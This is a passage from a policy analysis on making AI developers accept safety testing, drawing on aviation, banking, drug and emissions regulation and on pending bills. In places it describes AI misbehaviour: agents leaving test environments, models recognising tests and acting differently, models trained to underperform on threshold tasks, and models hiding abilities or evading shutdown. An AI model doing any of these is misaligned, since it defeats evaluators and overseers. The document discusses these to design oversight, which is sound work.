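Exclusions make such schemes politically sustainable. Reynard believed that if the original, broader waiver had survived in 1979, pressure for stronger enforcement would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system.

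### Shelter for offenders, silence for the public

That pressure came from the FAA, whose head, Langhorne Bond, proposed abolishing the waiver in March 1979. He said that in 1976 and 1977 the agency had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, while the waiver had blocked another 116, about a quarter of the combined total. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have broken a rule.

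Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, examined the blocked cases. In about 28% of them, the agency had failed to ask NASA within the permitted 45 days whether anyone had filed a report. In another 40%, he found faults in the FAA's own equipment or procedures. By his figures, the waiver itself accounted for only about a third. The July 1979 compromise still met much of Bond's complaint by allowing the FAA to finish its investigations and record violations.

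These rules let some offenders escape punishment, but the public may still benefit. Punishing the Las Vegas pilot would not have corrected the controllers' procedure. The case for waiving a penalty is weaker when someone breaks a rule deliberately and reports it just to avoid punishment, so the waiver covers only inadvertent violations.

Secrecy is the harder problem. After the government dismissed most of its striking air traffic controllers in 1981, the FAA often cited a fall in reported near misses as a sign that flying was as safe as before. *Aviation Safety* (Moore 1987) describes how a consumer group obtained the raw reports under freedom-of-information law and found that many had never entered the FAA's database. Near misses had been rising, and the agency raised its count from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984.

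Those reports belonged to the FAA's own system, not NASA's. But if the law had shielded them, as it now shields flight data that airlines share with the FAA, the consumer group could not have obtained them. NASA reduces the risk of keeping such information from the public by publishing selected reports, about 7% of the total, without names in a searchable database. The reports can't be used to estimate how common a problem is, because people choose what to report and NASA does not investigate their accounts.

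### Where the aviation model fits AI

Some information about AI resembles a pilot's report. An engineer might see an agent leave its test environment, or a monitoring system fail to raise an alarm, without any harm. Other companies could be running similar systems with the same weakness. A neutral body could collect such accounts, remove the names and warn everyone.

Keeping reports anonymous would be harder in AI, because only a few companies build the most advanced models, and a detailed account might identify the company or even the engineer. Reports made only inside a company have a different weakness. *ASRS*, a paper from about 2002 on the case for confidential reporting, warned that an organisation may suppress information that makes it look bad or helps its competitors. AI companies' internal safety teams face the same temptation.

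An adverse finding about a model is much less like a pilot's report. The FAA could correct the Las Vegas procedure without any loss to the pilot. If an institute finds that a model is dangerous, the obvious remedy may be to delay or limit the model, which is the loss its developer hoped to avoid. A government cannot sensibly promise to ignore the finding, but it can still keep the finding from leading to some other consequences.

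### Punishment and precaution

In aviation, a pilot who makes an honest mistake may avoid a suspension but can still lose the right to fly if the mistake reveals incompetence. The same exception applies to companies that disclose their own violations under a separate FAA policy. AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* warned that if the agency doubts a company is qualified to operate, it can shut the company down until the company resolves the matter.

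An AI law could likewise forbid officials to use test results for fines or prosecutions but let them delay a dangerous model. How much this would help depends on how much of the developer's loss comes from the delay. In the earlier example, a developer facing a loss of $1 billion would agree to a test if its loss after a voluntary test fell below $800 million. If $700 million of the loss came from the delay and $300 million from penalties and other retaliation, removing the $300 million would be enough for the developer to agree. It would still refuse if the delay accounted for $900 million. If the government had no other way of discovering the danger, the threshold would be $400 million, and the developer would refuse in both cases.

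The government also has less formal punishment to waive, since a developer with a dangerous model has usually broken no rule. The developer has more to fear from lost government contracts, bad publicity or something like the Defense Department's "supply-chain risk" label for Anthropic. A useful promise not to penalize developers would have to cover contracts and such labels as well as fines, and bind agencies other than the institute. The confidentiality terms of the June 2026 order do not clearly bind those other agencies.

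Keeping reported information out of private lawsuits requires legislation. In 2000 the FAA said it had no power to resolve airlines' fear of being sued over flight data. Congress resolved much of that problem for hospitals. A similar law could stop customers or investors from using a testing institute's working papers against a developer in court, while still letting them sue over harm they could prove in other ways.

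Developers might ask for the ban that airlines won in 2001, which covered remedial as well as punitive use of reported information. The FAA could accept this because its inspectors can visit an airline and collect fresh evidence. An institute examining a model that a company uses only internally may have no evidence except what the company shows it, so the same ban could leave it unable to act at all.

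A government can make a precaution look less like a punishment by saying in advance which result would cause a delay, how long the delay could last without a review, and what the developer would have to fix to end it. Honest developers would still lose sales, but they would have less reason to suspect that officials were using safety as a pretext.

### The tester and the decision-maker

Like NASA, AISI has no enforcement power, so it cannot itself restrict a model. But it reports to ministers who might, so developers still have reason to worry. NASA's independence reassured pilots largely because NASA kept their names from the FAA. An institute that finds a dangerous model cannot keep its identity from the government, which has to know which model to restrict.

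Testers who read six months of a company's records to measure AI research automation might also notice that managers had missed a deadline in the company's safety policy or quarrelled about a product. Under a rule like NASA's, the testers would pass on only the finding about automation and any evidence of crime. The developer would then risk one known consequence instead of an open-ended search for faults.

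The American arrangements combine the roles more closely, because the NSA director both sets and applies the threshold for a covered model, and some senior CAISI officials may move to the White House.

Bond described the drawbacks of separation in 1979, complaining that NASA's reports were often nearly a year old and that the FAA could not verify them because it did not know who had written them. An official who received only a one-line conclusion from an institute would have similar trouble verifying it, and might be unable to defend a restriction in court. The institute would need to hand over the evidence for that conclusion, and the developer should be able to see and challenge it. Handing over only that evidence would exclude material unrelated to the threshold, but it would not give the developer anything like a pilot's anonymity.

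### Commercial secrets and the published conclusion

The public needs to know that a model has crossed a threshold, when it did so and how sure the testers are. An institute could publish that information and keep confidential what the public does not need, such as the developer's computing budget or a list of its unfinished projects, much as bank examiners do with what they read in a bank's files.

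Airlines give the FAA summaries of their flight data and keep the underlying records. Figures combined across AI developers would work badly. Suppose that agents complete 60% of research tasks at one developer and 20% at each of four others. The average of 28% would conceal that one company had passed a 50% threshold. A useful declaration would have to identify that developer, at least to the government.

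Someone outside the institute should also be able to check the secret evidence. Otherwise the public would have to trust the institute's account, as it once trusted the FAA's near-miss figures. A small panel of scientists with security clearance could read the full records and state publicly whether the evidence supported the institute's conclusion. Developers would have to trust a few more people with their secrets, so its members should have no stake in a rival company and should face penalties for leaks.

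## Legal powers of access, and other ways to make refusal costly

Use limits reduce what a developer loses by cooperating. A government can also require developers to accept tests, or increase what they lose by refusing. In the access inequality, B + S > (p − q)L, that means raising S, the developer's loss from refusing, or q, the chance of a restriction without a test. Legislators did this long ago for banks, medicines and cars, but regulators in all three industries still had trouble learning what they needed or acting on it.

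### Bank examiners

An American bank cannot refuse an examination. Federal law lets examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They carry out a full examination every 12 to 18 months, and anyone who corruptly obstructs one can go to prison for up to five years.

Examiners grade each bank from 1 (best) to 5, but the results stay secret, and even the bank may not publish its grade. This secrecy protects depositors as well as the bank's reputation, because news of a poor grade could start a run, which examiners want to prevent. A bank that gives examiners a legally privileged document can still claim privilege against anyone else, including an opponent in a lawsuit.

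Examiners can also read loan files, board minutes and internal risk models. An institute would need this kind of access to measure AI research automation. With such powers, the institute in the earlier example could have asked for the company's records in January instead of waiting 151 days for an invitation.

### Silicon Valley Bank, 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, which served many technology start-ups, failed on 10 March 2023. Its assets had grown from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. It had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling securities. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day.

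Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led a review that the central bank published on 28 April 2023 together with confidential letters to the bank. The supervisors had seen a good deal:

- In November 2021 they issued six findings about the bank's ability to raise cash in a crisis, but still rated its liquidity satisfactory.
- In May 2022 they criticised its board and its risk management.
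- In August 2022 they downgraded its governance and started work on an agreement that would commit it to repairs.
- In November 2022 they issued a finding about how it modelled interest rates.
- When the bank failed, 31 findings were open, about three times the average for similar banks, and the agreement was unfinished.

Barr concluded that supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses and done too little about those they found. He blamed a culture that favoured "the continued accumulation of supporting evidence", and staff told his reviewers they had felt pressure to meet a higher burden of proof. Congress and the Federal Reserve had also loosened the rules for banks of this size.

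This is a single failure, and the public rarely hears about banks whose problems supervisors fixed in private. Still, it shows that a right of access removes only one cause of delay. An institute that had access from the first day would still need the other 84 days in the dated example, and a cautious one could take much longer. Secrecy makes banks easier to examine, but it also meant that no depositor or journalist could ask why the 31 findings were still open.

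### Medicines

A company may not sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, and the agency does not approve drugs without trial data. If a drug has a 60% chance of approval, submitting the data lowers the chance of a ban from 100% to 40%. The company will therefore want the review even if its drug is mediocre.

At first, the rule let companies test unapproved drugs on people without notifying the agency. In September 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The agency's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence of safety, and the drug was still unapproved when doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects in late 1961. But Merrell had already given it to more than 1,000 American doctors for "investigational" use, and about 20,000 patients took it. Congress tightened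 the law in 1962, and companies have since had to notify the agency before they test a drug on people.

A similar gap would matter more for AI. Merrell could make little money from thalidomide before approval, but an AI company can profit from a model it never sells by using it to write code for the next one. If a law requires approval only before release, q is 100% for public models but may still be close to zero for internal ones.

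What the regulator knows also doesn't automatically reach the public. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the agency's files on 74 antidepressant trials with what medical journals had published. The agency had judged 51% of the trials positive, but 94% of the published trials appeared positive, because companies had left most of the unfavourable results unpublished or presented them as favourable. Doctors who relied on the journals were misled about these drugs, even though the agency held the full record.

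### Volkswagen

American regulators must certify a car's emissions before the manufacturer can sell it. The official test runs the car through a fixed driving pattern on rollers in a laboratory. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen's diesels carried software that used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect the test. The software turned the pollution controls fully on in the laboratory and reduced them on the road.

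The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group, paid West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars in ordinary driving. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW X5 mostly stayed within the limit. After the researchers published their results in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and recalled cars for a software update that did little to fix the problem. It admitted in September 2015 that it had used software to cheat emissions tests, after regulators refused to certify its 2016 diesels until it explained the excess emissions. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

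The road tests revealed the problem, and regulators were able to force an explanation because they could withhold certification. An institute with a legal right to test AI models would also need both an independent check and the power to compel an explanation. Its staff could send the same tasks to a model through the developer's official test connection and through ordinary customer accounts, and look for differences. Any deception may not be deliberate, since a model can recognise a test without anyone having intended it to. For a model that only the company's employees use, the closest equivalent to a road test is a sample of real work from the company's logs.

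### The European power to evaluate

The European Union can already compel access to AI models. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, evaluate general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, when a company's documents are not enough to show whether it is complying with the law. For the most capable models, the Commission can also investigate risks to the Union as a whole, particularly after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. It may appoint outside experts and demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code.

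Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the companies' duties began.

The powers have limits that matter for AI research automation. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. It is also meant to leave out models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. A company can also avoid the law by withholding a model from Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with its more advanced Llama models, citing unpredictable regulation. Refusal then costs the company its European business, which is a large loss if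 the product is meant for the general public but no loss if the model is only used internally.

### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious American proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to organise evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test | Who could block a model | Status in early December 2026 |
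|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft, published 2 December |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The regulator, whose approval every release would need | Introduced in the Senate, 3 December |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | The government, by emergency order | Introduced in the House in July, since revised |

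The SAFE AI Act, drafted by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, comes closest to bank supervision. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, which would close the gap that thalidomide exposed. The Act would also let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could use these powers to ban, in effect, fully automated AI research. No other proposal would give a declaration on that subject such direct consequences. If testing were voluntary, a developer would have a strong reason to keep such evaluators out.

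The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers under the SAFE AI Act would begin almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. TasteVal estimated that the research efficiency of leading models doubles every three months. If that rate held, they would become 64 times as efficient over those 18 months. The quality of their results, which TasteVal found to be improving much more slowly, would rise by a factor of about 2.4. An institute would still need voluntary access throughout that time, and companies would know that the measures were coming.

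The original FRONTIER Act gives the most detail on how outside testers might work. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers would each have to hire a licensed verification organisation and let it see unredacted records at any time. If the organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, sale or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a final one. The order would have to state what the developer must do to have it lifted, and the developer could request a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

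Those time limits and conditions give developers some of the predictability that the June 2026 framework lacks. But *Congress moves at tech pace*, the Canary Institute's critique of the July bill, found that the duty to refer would reach only about five companies. The bill gave the new regulator no money and no power to demand documents or issue subpoenas, so it would have had to act on whatever companies and their verifiers sent in.

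Verifiers who depend on the companies for their income may also treat them leniently. In 2013, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues reported on a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where pollution auditors whom factories chose and paid often recorded emissions just below the legal limit. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors became 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Congress could copy the whole arrangement cheaply because there are so few developers.

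Narrower bills are also pending. A September 2025 bill from Senator Josh Hawley would have the Energy Department set up a compulsory testing programme within 90 days of enactment and impose fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems develop their successors on their own.

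None of these bills has become law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. The White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, as Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June.

### How large a fine would have to be

A legal duty raises S by the penalty for breaking it. In the example with a possible loss of $1 billion, the developer refused the test because the test's expected cost of $60 million exceeded B and S, which totaled $40 million. The July FRONTIER bill set civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a single continuing violation could close that $20 million gap in 20 days.

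In the AI research automation example, L was $5 billion, q was zero and the expected cost was $500 million. The same daily fine would take 460 days to close the $460 million gap. The European maximum of 3% of annual turnover would close it sooner, since it comes to $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

Fines work less well against a developer that lets testers in but gives them poor conditions for testing. Suppose regulators could detect and prove this only one time in ten. The expected cost of a $600 million fine would then be $60 million, far too little to deter the developer in the automation example. Lawmakers can require a company to grant access, but they will find it harder to define how much its engineers must help testers. Even institutes with full legal powers would still depend on the company's willingness to provide that help.

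### Britain's position

British ministers have wavered on whether to bind AI developers by law. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would make the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding, but no such law followed. In evidence to Parliament on 8 July 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach, but he defended the voluntary system, according to eWeek. By August the government had announced no plan to make pre-release testing compulsory.

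Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, just as it requires approval for medicines. But if the White House again asked companies not to give AISI a model before American testers had finished, a company under a British duty would have to disobey one of the two governments or delay its British launch. For a company based in California, delaying would probably be the easiest choice.

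### The case for staying voluntary

Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who set up AISI, argued against legislating early in October 2023, asking how governments could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". His government added in February 2024 that binding measures introduced too soon could "quickly become out of date". In the United States, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said when he relaunched CAISI in 2025 that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", referring to earlier rules that he thought officials had justified on the pretext of national security.

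Supporters of regulation share part of this worry. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examines California's SB 53, a law that makes large developers publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. The paper warns that acting too early "risks entrenching ineffective policies", while waiting could leave people exposed. To address both risks, California let companies design their own safety measures, since they have much of the expertise, and gave officials ways to check the companies' claims.

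Voluntary schemes are faster to set up. The White House finished its testing framework 62 days after the June order, whereas the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. A law also needs tests that work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the main requirements of a blueprint for a federal framework rely on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". Forcing companies to submit to tests that nobody trusts could use up political support and produce little evidence.

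The second argument concerns technical help. AISI's staff have received non-public tools and explanations that the drafters of a statute would not have thought to list. An engineer who wants the test to succeed will tell the testers if the model performs badly with their software, while one following a lawyer's instructions may answer only the question asked. The third argument is that companies share more with people they trust. AISI's joint work with Anthropic on the July incident is modest evidence for this.

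Opponents of voluntary testing argue mainly that it covers only developers who agree to it. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, quotes her saying that "no industry gets to police itself". Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, welcomes the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but wants the law to require them everywhere.

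The arguments about help and trust are strong reasons to keep some access voluntary, but weak reasons to have no legal minimum. Bank examiners have legal powers and still hold informal conversations with bankers every week. Even Iran left in place the cameras that its basic agreement required. A law that guaranteed a minimum, such as early access to a model with its safeguards off and to a few internal records, would let institutes negotiate for more without risking the loss of all access. Since the export controls of June 2026, American developers have negotiated "voluntary" terms with a government that has shown it can switch off their products, so the argument from trust is also weaker than it was in 2023.

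### A public record of access

Institutes can discourage refusal without waiting for a law. They could start by publishing who let them test what, along with the details of each test that they would need to record anyway to distinguish caution from avoidance. This would raise S, since customers, investors and journalists would notice a refusal. It could also increase the consequences of a shallow test, which now has almost none.

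In the $1 billion example, S would have to rise from $15 million to more than $35 million before the developer agreed to a full test. A public record could plausibly raise S that much for a company that markets itself as careful, but it would have little effect on a company whose customers care mostly about price. The record would also help prevent unfair suspicion. In September 2026, an entry for Mythos 5.1 mentioning a White House request would have saved outsiders several weeks of guessing about Anthropic's motives.

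The institute would need the companies' agreement to publish some of these details, and a reluctant company could make confidentiality a condition of access. Companies might also tailor the access they give to whatever the record measures. If it counted days of access, a company might give an institute 20 days with slow connections and nobody to answer its questions. And the institute could not record a refusal to share an internal model it had never heard of.

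### Treating refusal as evidence

Officials could go further and draw an adverse inference from a refusal. If this raised q from 4% to 8% in the $1 billion example, the test would add only $20 million to the developer's expected loss, so the developer would agree to it.

The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, already does something similar in trade cases. When it investigates whether a foreign company is selling goods in the United States at unfairly low prices, it sends the company a questionnaire but cannot force it to answer. If the company fails to cooperate "to the best of its ability", officials may choose the facts least favourable to it, and it usually pays a higher duty. This works because foreign companies want to sell in America, and the "best of its ability" wording protects those that tried to answer but could not.

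A developer may have real security reasons to refuse a test, and an adverse inference could punish it for them. Suppose that 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and that testing is refused by the developers of 12 dangerous models and 12 harmless ones, the latter because they fear leaks or lack staff. Officials who treated every refusal as a sign of danger would be wrong half the time. If the institute offered to test securely on the company's own premises, perhaps only 4 developers of harmless models would still refuse. If the 12 developers of dangerous models also still refused, three-quarters of the remaining refusals would involve dangerous models.

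The inference is therefore fairer and more accurate once the institute has removed the good reasons for refusing. Acting on it also requires a restriction that officials can lawfully impose on suspicion alone.

### Conditions on government purchases

A government can decide to buy AI only from companies whose models an institute has tested. Officials can often do this under existing purchasing rules. A developer that refuses testing then loses government contracts, which raises S. If it earns a 20% profit on government sales, losing $100 million in contracts costs it $20 million, just enough for it to agree in the $1 billion example. In the AI research automation example, the contracts would have to be worth $2.3 billion.

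Making testing access a condition of government purchases has no effect on a company that sells little to the government. Such a condition also tends to cover only the model on sale. To cover internal systems, the purchasing department would have to demand information about models it is not buying, which contractors would resist.

The government may not keep its word either. If the best model for defending its networks came from a company that had refused a test, officials would be tempted to grant an exception, and every exception would lower S for the next company. Officials who control contracts can also use them to punish a developer for something unrelated to safety. A developer that has seen Anthropic labelled a supply-chain risk may not believe that agreeing to a test will spare it further pressure.

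### The same trigger for tested and untested models

A restriction eliminates the gap between p and q if it applies to every model of a certain kind, whether or not an institute has tested it. Suppose a government announced that once one model had shown a dangerous ability, any model trained with as much computing power would face the same delay until its developer proved it safe. A developer could no longer avoid the delay by refusing a test, but it could use a test to help prove its model safe and end the delay.

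Computing power is a crude measure, though, so the rule would delay harmless models and miss small ones trained by efficient methods. It could also encourage developers to refuse together, as in the example of two companies facing a common restriction. The government would need an existing power, such as export control, to delay models that nobody had examined.

The trigger for government action can be an event instead of a test result. *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, from the office of Rep. Lieu, describes a bill that would let the Homeland Security Secretary shut down or slow a model after certain events. These include an attempt by the model to hide its abilities or evade a shutdown order, a loss of control, and conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. A developer cannot avoid such a trigger by keeping testers out, and might want their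 help in preventing the event. But a trigger based on deaths or damage applies only after the harm is done, and an attempt to evade shutdown might remain unknown outside the company.

### Thresholds agreed beforehand

An institute could also agree with developers, before any test, on which result would lead to which response. In the first worked example, where the possible loss is $500 million, a developer that estimated p at 15% because the rules were secret would refuse a test. If it could read the rules and found that p was 10%, it would accept.

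Clear thresholds reassure only developers who expect their models to stay below them. If a developer's own tests show that its model will cross a threshold, the developer knows that p is close to 100%, and the expected cost of the government test rises to about $480 million. Published thresholds therefore work best alongside some consequence for refusing access. They also give companies a reason to stop just short of the threshold, or to train a model to do worse on the tasks that define it.

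Negotiating the threshold would be difficult because developers would want it to be high. Anthropic's draft bill from October 2026 gives an idea of what they might first propose. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

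A spokesperson called the proposals sensible. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Both may be right, because a company is more willing to be tested when a narrow trigger makes the test less likely to have consequences.

AI research automation would rarely meet such a standard. An institute might show that AI was doing most of a company's research without identifying an imminent attack or escape. Under Anthropic's draft and the July FRONTIER bill, whose definition is very similar, p for that finding would be low. Developers would have little to fear from disclosing it, and the government could do little in response.

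### Evidence that needs no consent

The last way to raise q is to find the danger without the developer's help. Tests of public models can reveal dangerous hacking capabilities, but an institute's most likely independent source on AI research automation is one of the developer's employees.

Many employees seem to care about the subject. The Office of Rep. Whitesides says that more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. But signing a public statement alongside their chief executive is much safer for employees than reporting their employer.

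SB 53 protects some safety staff in California from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger. The July FRONTIER bill would have set up a confidential channel that anyone could use, but it left out the job protections from an earlier draft. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that employees who reported a problem could therefore lose their jobs. Even without new protections, an institute could give developers' staff a secure way to contact it and publish how it handles their reports.

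Insiders can be wrong, and each may see only a small part of the work, so their reports would usually justify a request for records instead of a declaration. Even so, a modest chance of a report changes the developer's calculation. In the AI research automation example, each percentage point added to q lowers the expected cost of the test by $50 million. If purchasing conditions and a public record together raised B + S from $40 million to $160 million, the developer would still refuse a test with an expected cost of $500 million. If a reporting channel also raised q from zero to 4%, the cost would fall to $300 million, and the developer would still refuse. If an adverse inference then raised q to 8%, the cost would fall to $100 million, and the developer would agree.

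A company could lower q again by letting fewer people see how much of its research is done by AI. But this would hamper the engineers responsible for safety, who need the same figures.
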